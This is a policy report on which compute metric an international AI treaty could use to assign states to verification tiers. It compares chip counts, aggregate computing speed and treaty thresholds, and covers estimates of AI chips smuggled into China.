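# Choosing the compute metric that assigns states to AI verification tiers

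## What a tier metric is and what it has to do

A tier metric is the measured quantity that would be used to set how closely inspectors look at each state under an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The idea belongs to compute governance, the part of AI policy that tries to oversee AI development through the computing hardware ("compute") it needs. Parties to such an agreement would not need equal assurance about every other party. A state with several million AI chips can train a model close to the most capable of its time, while a state with a few hundred spread over its universities cannot. A tiered agreement would put heavy obligations on the larger holder and light ones on the smaller, so its drafters would need a number that distinguishes them.

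Compute is the natural place to look for that number. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace, while chips are physical and countable, and large numbers of them sit in big buildings that draw a lot of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this case and adds that a verification system would need the consent of relatively few players, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

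### Grading inspection by state

The lightest form of oversight is a declaration, in which a state reports its own compute to the other parties or to an agency. Heavier forms add outside checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Its staff would first check that companies had published the safety documents they promised. They would then monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal the content of the computation, and later visit data centers to examine randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the heaviest oversight of these, with inspectors at first having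 ongoing physical access to the chips. Belfield's agency would move through its steps over the years, whereas a tiered treaty would use them all at once, each for a different group of states.

Verification tiers are useful because states and companies resist intrusion. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of a state's compute could reveal strategic information.

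The treaty should grade states and not just facilities because the measures against hiding facilities apply to whole countries. Inspecting every large data center would already mean more visits for countries that have more of them, but it would cover only the facilities that states admit to. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, a regime that cannot find hidden facilities monitors only the compute that its members choose to show. The measures against hiding include challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspect sites), access to electricity records and a national register of chips. Somebody has to decide which countries must accept them.

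No AI treaty in force sorts states into tiers by compute, and no published proposal appears to. The closest proposals use other criteria. Belfield would let a state import large quantities of the best chips if it joins the agency and complies with its rules, regardless of how much compute it has. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the first seats on a governing council because of their political weight and their lead in AI, without setting a compute figure. Trager and colleagues, in a 2023 scheme that Belfield discusses, would certify whole jurisdictions, as the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping do. The draft text in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) binds all State Parties to the same two thresholds. They may not develop AI systems above one, and the other triggers regulation. The wider field is also young.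 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most verification mechanisms well suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those available now are of limited use for a treaty.

A tier rule must specify what to measure (the metric), the value at which obligations change (the threshold) and which state each chip counts toward (the attribution rule). Suppose an American company owns 50,000 chips in a Malaysian data center and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips count toward Malaysia if the rule goes by location, the United States if it goes by ownership and China if it goes by use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent data-center capacity in another jurisdiction to escape verification that depends on where the hardware is.

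Thresholds also go out of date faster than metrics. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold that separates two groups of states today may not separate them in three years, even if the metric is still sound. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals of 2023 to early 2025, reports that Miotti and Wasil want the parties to reconsider the threshold at least once a year, and that other researchers want a revision every couple of months.

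### The units

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, and a server often holds eight of them.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. The number of FLOP measures how much work is done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware does it. *Article II* of the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the combined speed of sixteen H100 chips at 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, or 990 trillion (close to 10¹⁵) each. At that speed, one H100 performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

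Other chips are faster or slower, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The count depends on the numerical precision at which speed is measured. The 990 trillion operations per second above is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the same chip does about twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

A cluster is a set of accelerators with network links fast enough for them to work on one task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building make a cluster of 24 chips, which is large enough for the draft treaty to cover.

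Data-center operators tend to state the size of a site in megawatts (MW), the electrical power it can supply to its computers. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100e with about 10 MW, or roughly one kilowatt per chip, including the chip's share of the server. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the number of H100e per megawatt rises over time.

Training is the computation that produces a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s would need about three months to do that at half their top speed, which is the rate Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The same chips can do both, which causes much of the difficulty discussed in later sections.

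### What existing proposals put thresholds on

Koopmanschap and Barten collected eight proposals on how to verify or enforce an AI agreement, four of which include numerical thresholds. These four are Scher and colleagues' draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table lists their thresholds. Conversions into H100s assume 990 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

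| Proposal | Training run regulated from | Training run prohibited from | Hardware regulated from | Hardware prohibited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
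| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

"Regulated" means that the developer or operator needs a licence in Miotti's and Aguirre's schemes, and that the authorities monitor the activity in Scher's. The prohibition on training starts at a threshold a thousand times lower in the strictest proposal than in the laxest, and the threshold for regulating hardware differs by a factor of about 60. Older proposals set even lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP for training.

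The two kinds of limit complement each other, because work is speed multiplied by time. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator who stays under a hardware limit that low has little chance of completing a prohibited run unnoticed, at least while it has only one such group of chips.

Graded obligations are therefore not new in this literature. Scholefield and colleagues also describe schemes with a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may train, and a third, above which nobody may. But all of these schemes grade training runs and groups of chips, regardless of which state they are in. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP has the same status in Kuala Lumpur as in California. A state with one 20-chip server room has the same obligations for that room as a state with ten thousand such rooms has for each of them.

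To assign states to tiers, a treaty needs one figure per country, which it can get by adding up values across facilities or taking the largest value. Of the five candidates in this report, installed accelerators, aggregate computing speed and data-center power capacity are sums, while the largest single cluster and the largest training run are maxima. A country with a hundred small data centers and a country with one giant campus can score the same on the sums and very differently on the maxima.

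### Three tests for a metric

The first test of a tier metric is whether another party, using public records and its national technical means (satellites and other ways of observing a state without its cooperation), can estimate the value well enough to tell which side of the threshold the state is on. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes such unilateral methods as a poor guide to what a rival's chips are computing, but a useful one to the broad shape of its activity, such as investment in compute or power infrastructure. Tier placement requires only the broad shape. If the threshold is 100,000 H100e and outside estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, a state that appears to have 3,000 or 5 million is easy to place. A state that appears to have 150,000 may have anywhere from 75,000 to 300,000, so outsiders cannot place it without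 its help.

The second test is whether a metric is hard to misreport, meaning that a state that wants a different tier cannot change its recorded value without great expense or a serious risk that others will notice. This test has to be strict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes opponents who may spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) looks only for methods that would hold up against states determined to conceal what they do. A quantity can pass the first test and do poorly on this one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders can mostly detect a facility of 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding it, but if somebody is, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e.

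An operator can also change the count without lying. Unless the treaty defines a cluster by its network links as well as its address, an operator with 32 chips and a limit of 16 can put half of them in another building without breaking any rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work on compute accounting that acknowledges that ambiguities in how to count leave loopholes of this sort. Such a loophole affects a state's tier placement in the same way as a false declaration, so the second test covers it too.

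The third test is whether the metric tracks frontier capability, meaning that it ranks states by their capacity to train models at or near the level of the most capable of the day, rather than by how much AI service they sell. Two states might each hold 100,000 H100e, one with all of them in a single developer's cluster and the other with them spread across twenty data centers and used to answer customers' questions. A good metric would rank the first state higher. How much higher is debatable, because the second state could switch its chips to training, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train one model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, the difference between the two states is much smaller. The test therefore concerns what a state could train if it chose to, and its present use of its chips is only evidence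 of that.

### Errors and their costs

Random error arises when analysts lack good information, for example because an image is blurred, a permit is outdated, or they guess wrong about which chips are in a building. It makes estimates too high about as often as too low, shrinks when analysts combine independent sources, and matters only for states near the threshold. Deliberate misreporting biases estimates in one direction, normally downward. More data of the same kind does not reduce it, because a state that hides a site from one satellite has probably hidden it from the next one too. It is also most likely in the states whose placement matters most. Better measurement, or some tolerance around the threshold, can address random error, but the parties need penalties and sources that the state does not control to deal with misreporting. A state with moderate holdings might also have a reason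 to exaggerate them if large holdings brought a seat on a council like the one Scher and colleagues describe.

Either kind of error can put a state in a higher or lower tier than its true capacity for frontier AI warrants. A state placed too high spends money and exposes secrets for inspections from which other states learn very little. Inspectors spend time there that they could have spent elsewhere, and a government that expects to be placed too high may refuse to sign. Tiers may also cause resentment. Belfield concedes that critics could call his own scheme for restricting chip exports an unfair divide of the kind they see in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that might resent it. A published number that applies to everyone is at least easier to defend than a list of countries.

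Placing a state in too low a tier creates less of a day-to-day burden than placing it too high, but may do far more harm in the end. The state can train a frontier model under obligations written for states that lack that ability. If other states discover or even suspect this, they lose much of their reason to keep to the agreement.

Which mistake is worse depends on what the treaty is for. Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent an AI that could end humanity, deliberately choose low thresholds because they think one set too high could be disastrous. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Puri's argument that simply moving compute thresholds to catch attacks from small AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Moving a threshold up or down reduces one kind of misplacement but increases the other, so the parties need a better metric to reduce both.

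### A count that parties could check

A metric that does well on all three tests may not exist, and arms control offers a precedent for what negotiators do in that case. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). For missiles, each side declared the actual number of warheads, and the other could check it by inspecting missiles picked at random. The treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Fifty bombers therefore counted as 50 warheads but could carry up to 1,000.

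The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains how the parties came to accept this. Neither country routinely keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would find none inside. The parties still had to assign each bomber something, so they chose an arbitrary number. The earlier START treaty of 1991 relied even more on agreed numbers. Each side counted the other's launchers and multiplied by an agreed number of warheads for each type. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but could carry 20, and its Soviet counterpart counted as 8 but could carry 16. Anyone who estimates a country's chips from the megawatts of its data centers uses the same method, multiplying something visible by a conventional factor.

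The bomber counting rule was partly a convenience for inspectors and partly a political bargain. *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) reports that the United States wanted to count the real warheads at bomber bases and Russia refused, possibly because it did not want inspectors there. Both sides also worried least about bombers, which are slow and can be recalled. The error they accepted was still large. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers, more than half of the entire limit.

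The treaty's last years also show how hard it is to measure from outside when a state is near a threshold. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, so the United States had to rely on its own technical means. In its compliance report for 2024, the United States could conclude only that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over it at times.

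A compute treaty could borrow the approach of New START's bomber rule, but its tiers would have to compare many states that use their chips in very different ways. New START had two parties with similar forces, and the undercount favoured both, the United States somewhat more because it had more bombers. A crude count will work for tiers only if it is off by about the same proportion for every state. Otherwise the errors will change which states land in which tier.

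## Counting installed accelerators

The most direct metric for assigning states to tiers is the number of AI chips installed in their data centers. Chips carry serial numbers, so a government can declare how many it has and an inspector can check the figure rack by rack. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as one chip and when a chip is considered installed, and these definitions could change a state's total by a factor of two.

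### What to count

Drafters could define an AI chip by its technical features, as US export controls do, or by a list of makers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, covers accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out the smaller Chinese designers and Meta, which has deployed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate in a newsletter on Chinese technology, covers nine of the smaller Chinese designers, including Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon. Its figures for the nine add up to about 1.2 million chips with the combined speed of only about 200,000 H100s, so including them would affect a count of chips much more than a measure of computing power.

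Gaming cards raise a similar problem because they can run AI software. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, but expect that better training methods for slow networks will make such cards more useful to someone breaking an agreement. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats them as a marginal source of compute. Counting gaming cards would extend the treaty to home and office computers, so drafters would probably exclude them and review the exclusion periodically.

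A single product can count as one chip or two, depending on whether a state counts dies, which are individual pieces of silicon, or packages, which are the finished components that go into a server. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two dies in one package. Nvidia named its Blackwell rack NVL72 after its 72 packages. In March 2025 it announced a successor that also had 72 packages but was named NVL144, after the number of dies. By January 2026 it had gone back to using 72 in the name. A state with a thousand of these racks has 72,000 chips if it counts packages and 144,000 if it counts dies. The package is the better unit for a treaty because it is what operators buy, install and replace.

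"Installed" needs a definition as well. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million H100e were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The rest were in transit, in servers awaiting delivery or in buildings without power. Stored chips can be put to use quickly. The American cloud company CoreWeave told investors that it had deployed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips within weeks of getting access to space for them. A tier metric that ignored stored chips would therefore miss capacity that a state could soon use.

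The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this difficulty by counting every chip that a party possesses. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips either, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. That is reasonable when measuring computing power, but old chips matter more in a plain count, where a slow chip from 2020 adds as much as a new one.

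### Equal counts and unequal capacity

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and began shipping the B200 at the very end of 2024. By ChinaTalk's conversions, an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, and a B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so one B200 is about as fast as eight A100s. A count of accelerators would put a state with 100,000 A100s in the same tier as a state with 100,000 B200s, even though the first has about 32,000 H100e and the second about 250,000.

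Export controls keep these errors from cancelling out, as they mostly would if every state had a similar mix of old and new chips. The most common Nvidia chip in China is the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American rules. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, with the combined speed of 224,000 H100s. American companies had no reason to buy the H20, so counting chips overstates China's capacity relative to the United States.

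A threshold stated in chips also becomes stricter or laxer without anyone amending it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPU accelerators rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. A state that replaced old chips one for one with new ones could multiply its capacity and stay in the same tier.

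### Estimating a count from outside

Outsiders can start with production, because several steps in the supply chain depend on only a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten list three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), one that dominates advanced packaging (TSMC) and one that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits (ASML). Each of these steps gives a separate check on the total number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to calculate the memory, packaging and wafers that a given number of chips would require, and how to compare the result with industry estimates of supply. An estimate of chip sales would be too high if it required more memory than the three makers could have shipped.

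This check is weaker for China than for any other state, because China also makes AI chips at home. Both the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and TSMC have made Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI takes its figures for Huawei from analysts and press reports, and assumes that Huawei sold everything it made.

Production or sales figures for a chip maker usually come from dividing its revenue by its average chip price. AMD reported $390 million of sales in 2025 from the MI308X, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $12,000, that is 32,500 chips. Most cases are harder because companies sell several models at different prices and do not break down their revenue by model. Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly run from about two-thirds to one and a half times its central estimate. It is most confident about Nvidia, which publishes the most, and least confident about Amazon,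 whose chips are for its own data centers and get little coverage from analysts.

The remaining step is to divide the chips among their buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this for the largest companies and for Chinese customers as a group. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers, the giant cloud and internet companies called "hyperscalers", account for about half of its data-center revenue. It then uses financial analysts' estimates of each company's share. For example, analysts attributed about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue up to 2024 to Microsoft. Since data centers made up 88% of Nvidia's total revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought no gaming cards, its share of data-center revenue was about 21%.

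Epoch AI checks these shares against what the companies spend. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's investment budget would have fallen while Meta was quickly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. It also corrects for bulk discounts. If the hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of sales and pay a fraction *d* less than other customers, their share of chips is (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times their share of revenue. With *h* at one half and *d* at 10%, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 6% more chips.

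CoreWeave's chips can be counted with less guesswork because the company disclosed 53,000 chips and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW, or about 1.47 kilowatts per chip. For 2025 it published only its power capacity, which rose to 850 MW. Epoch AI divided the added megawatts by the estimated power needs of the newer chip models and arrived at about 497,000 chips operating at year-end, or 520,000 including those awaiting power. The interval for the larger figure is 507,000 to 534,000, less than 3% either way. It might be wider if the assumptions about CoreWeave's mix of chips are wrong, but a published count from one year makes the next year's estimate much better.

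Epoch AI combines all the uncertain figures using Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to see how widely the results vary. About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power goes to owners that Epoch AI cannot list comprehensively. Many of them are "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. In several medium-sized states, these unlisted owners may hold most of the country's chips.

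The larger obstacle for a treaty is that these estimates assign chips to companies, but a tier metric must assign them to states. Epoch AI's ownership project does not cover where the chips are. Nvidia's accounts are little help because the company often sells to server assemblers rather than end customers. About a fifth of its revenue in its latest financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of those customers' data-center purchases were for end customers in the United States and Europe.

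Customs records offer another way to locate chips, and Epoch AI began publishing national estimates based on them in October 2026, but these records also have large gaps. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), an American think tank's study of trade in chips of all kinds, finds that reported imports and domestic production together account for only half of the chips that the United States uses. An analyst who relied on those records alone would have missed the other half, even if no one had hidden any chips.

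### What inspectors would add

Inspectors could remove most of these errors at the sites they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that they count the chips in each data center and set up cameras, mainly to confirm that the chips do not leave. Governments could start this immediately, since it requires access but no new technology. The draft by Scher and colleagues adds a register of the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of each party's chips, and requires 14 days' notice before any chip moves. It cites as a precedent the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties gave inventories of their capital ships and notified each other when they replaced one.

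Such a register would also settle the arguments over definitions, because once it lists every chip by model, the parties can calculate the total in packages, dies or H100e.

The agency could estimate how many chips are at undeclared sites by subtracting the chips it has counted worldwide from the number that factories have made. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes such chip accounts in detail and argues that methods with successful precedents in nuclear arms control could verify the accounts well enough to detect very large numbers of secret chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census based on chip makers' records could cover nearly all existing chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own most of them and already have to keep records for export control.

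However, the subtraction gives only a worldwide figure, so it does not show which state has the missing chips. If half a million chips were unaccounted for, every state near a threshold would be under some suspicion. The agency would need shipping records, intelligence or visits to suspect sites to narrow the list of states.

### Chips smuggled into China

The largest documented gap of this kind concerns China. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute, and the upper end would be more than half.

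Epoch AI combined two models to reach this estimate. The diversion model starts with chips that indictments and press investigations describe as missing or redirected from legitimate buyers, which come to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that prosecutors and journalists find roughly one diverted chip in four, so each known chip stands for about four. The report's main text gives a plausible detection rate of 10% to 80%, while a note in the same report gives 10% to 60%. This rate is the biggest source of uncertainty in the model. The result is about 530,000 H100e.

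The resale model uses sales in China to estimate how many chips were smuggled in. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then adds the chips that buyers import themselves, on the assumption that sellers handle roughly 82% of smuggled chips. This gives about 700,000 H100e.

The two models start at opposite ends of the trade and roughly agree, which is better evidence than either alone. But five of the cases in Epoch AI's diversion list also appear in its resale list, so the models share some evidence. Epoch AI averages the random draws from the two models, which narrows the combined interval and raises its midpoint. Because of the shared evidence, the interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

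Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025. The table gives the central figures from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals for the totals.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
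|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | no estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, total | no estimate | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | uses CNAS | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, total | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

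The estimates differ more in H100e than in chips because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the smuggled chips were recent models. The estimates are also not independent, since ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. New evidence can change them substantially. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to an American indictment in March 2026.

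Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations behind these numbers. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the H100e in Epoch AI's diversion list. The larger is the March 2026 indictment, in which American prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Supermicro of a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Epoch AI, the prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth arrived there. Fortune (2026) reports that the arrested Supermicro cofounder has pleaded not guilty, and that the case does not name the company or its other executives. The other large case, Megaspeed, rests on press reports. A plea deal supports the much smaller Hao Global case, which involves 1,776 H100s.

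A chip count gives little weight to smuggled chips, which would be the most important ones to find under a treaty on frontier AI. Epoch AI's 466,000 smuggled chips would be only about a tenth of all the AI chips that China has acquired, although they provide about a third of its computing power.

### Megaspeed and the Malaysian trade data

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, costing at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. A treaty agency would subtract installed chips from imported ones in the same way, but on a larger scale.

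The missing chips may have gone to China, but a gap in an inventory does not show where they are. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, has since mapped the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer under American scrutiny. The sum matches Megaspeed's imports. Investigators can trace a company's owners to learn whom to question, but this does not locate the chips.

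The trade statistics of Malaysia and China also differ. According to a September 2026 analysis reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers at the price per chip in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, but the data do not prove it, because countries often record the same trade differently. Some of the servers may also have contained no AI chips.

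Malaysian customs have intercepted some shipments. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The sender had declared them as computer components and meant to send them on to another, unnamed Asian country. The seizure was worth less than half a percent of the trade gap.

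Adding the Megaspeed gap, the trade gap and the Supermicro allegations together could count the same chips more than once. Their importance for tier placement depends on the state's total. A difference of fifty thousand chips would hardly affect China's total, but it is more than half of what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites and could decide Malaysia's tier if Malaysia were near a threshold.

### Chips mistaken for H100-equivalents

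Even specialists can confuse the two units. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, and that China owns 1.12 million of the rest. But Epoch AI's total appears to be in H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e.

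The Chinese figures confirm this. ChinaTalk, which takes most of its numbers from Epoch AI, lists China's legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD and its Huawei chips by model. These total about 3.2 million chips, with the combined speed of 1.16 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million is close to the total in H100 equivalents but only about a third of the chip count. Under a treaty with a threshold of two million chips, using their figure as a chip count would by itself put China in the wrong tier.

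It also changes what their limit on hidden compute means. They reason that about a million chips remain unaccounted for worldwide, so no secret cluster can be larger than that. If the unit is H100e, the limit equals about 400,000 B200s or more than three million A100s.

### Public counts for the five states

China is the only one of the five states for which public sources permit a rough count. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to about 4.4 million, and its estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to about 4.8 million. The total covers all chips China has acquired since 2020, including those that have since failed or never left storage.

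There appears to be no public count of the accelerators installed in the United States. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate attributes 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, but these are shares of computing power, and converting them to chip counts requires knowing the mix of chip models in each country.

France, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia have no public count either. Nvidia names France among the main customers in its "sovereign AI" category but gives no figure for any country. The category made up 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. If all the Megaspeed sites where Nvidia found 86,000 chips are in Malaysia, that number would be a minimum for the country. Any of the three governments could produce a better figure by asking its data-center operators.

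## Adding up computing speed

Adding up the speed of a state's chips corrects the worst fault of a plain count, which treats old and new chips alike. The aggregate computing speed *F* is the number of chips of each type, *n*, times that type's peak speed, *s*, summed over all types:

*F* = *n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + *n*₃*s*₃ + …

By the conversions given earlier, a state with 30,000 A100s and 20,000 B200s has about 10,000 + 50,000 = 60,000 H100e. Any error in the chip count carries over into this sum. The parties must also choose a unit of speed, and that choice can nearly double a state's total.

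### One chip in three units

Peak speed is the highest rate that a chip's maker advertises. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues about 500 large AI systems, leaves out "sparse" speeds. Chips reach these speeds, which are often twice as high, by skipping zeros.

A chip has several peak speeds because it calculates faster at lower precision, which means using fewer bits for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare lowering precision to writing "$15 billion" for a sum known to the cent. Developers mostly trained AI models with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, switched to 16-bit numbers late in that decade, and now seem to be moving to 8-bit. Outsiders cannot tell how far this move has gone because developers seldom report which precision they use.

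Pilz and colleagues convert a system into H100-equivalents by taking its speed at the lowest precision its chips support, but no lower than 8 bits, and dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed. American export controls use a third unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed in trillions of operations per second by bit length. The H100's TPP is 15,840 at both 16 bits (990 × 16) and 8 bits (1,980 × 8), because its speed doubles when the bit length halves.

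The units give different results for chips that run no faster with shorter numbers. The table compares an H100 with a hypothetical chip that has the same 16-bit speed but runs no faster at 8-bit.

| Unit | H100 | Chip without a faster 8-bit mode |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 990 | 990 |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 0.5 |
| TPP | 15,840 | 15,840 |

If developers train in 16-bit arithmetic, the two chips are equally useful, and H100-equivalents undervalue the second chip. If they train in 8-bit, the H100 is twice as fast, and TPP overvalues the second chip.

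### How the unit changes the gap between the United States and China

The choice of metric has a large effect on the comparison between the United States and China, the most important one a treaty would make. In March 2025, the operating American systems in Pilz and colleagues' catalogue had 7.7 times the Chinese total in H100-equivalents, but only 4.8 times in 16-bit speed. Pilz and colleagues write "almost 9 times", which neither pair of figures yields. The table also includes a projection of chip numbers from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

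| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, projected for end of 2025 (CSIS) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 |
| H100e, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |

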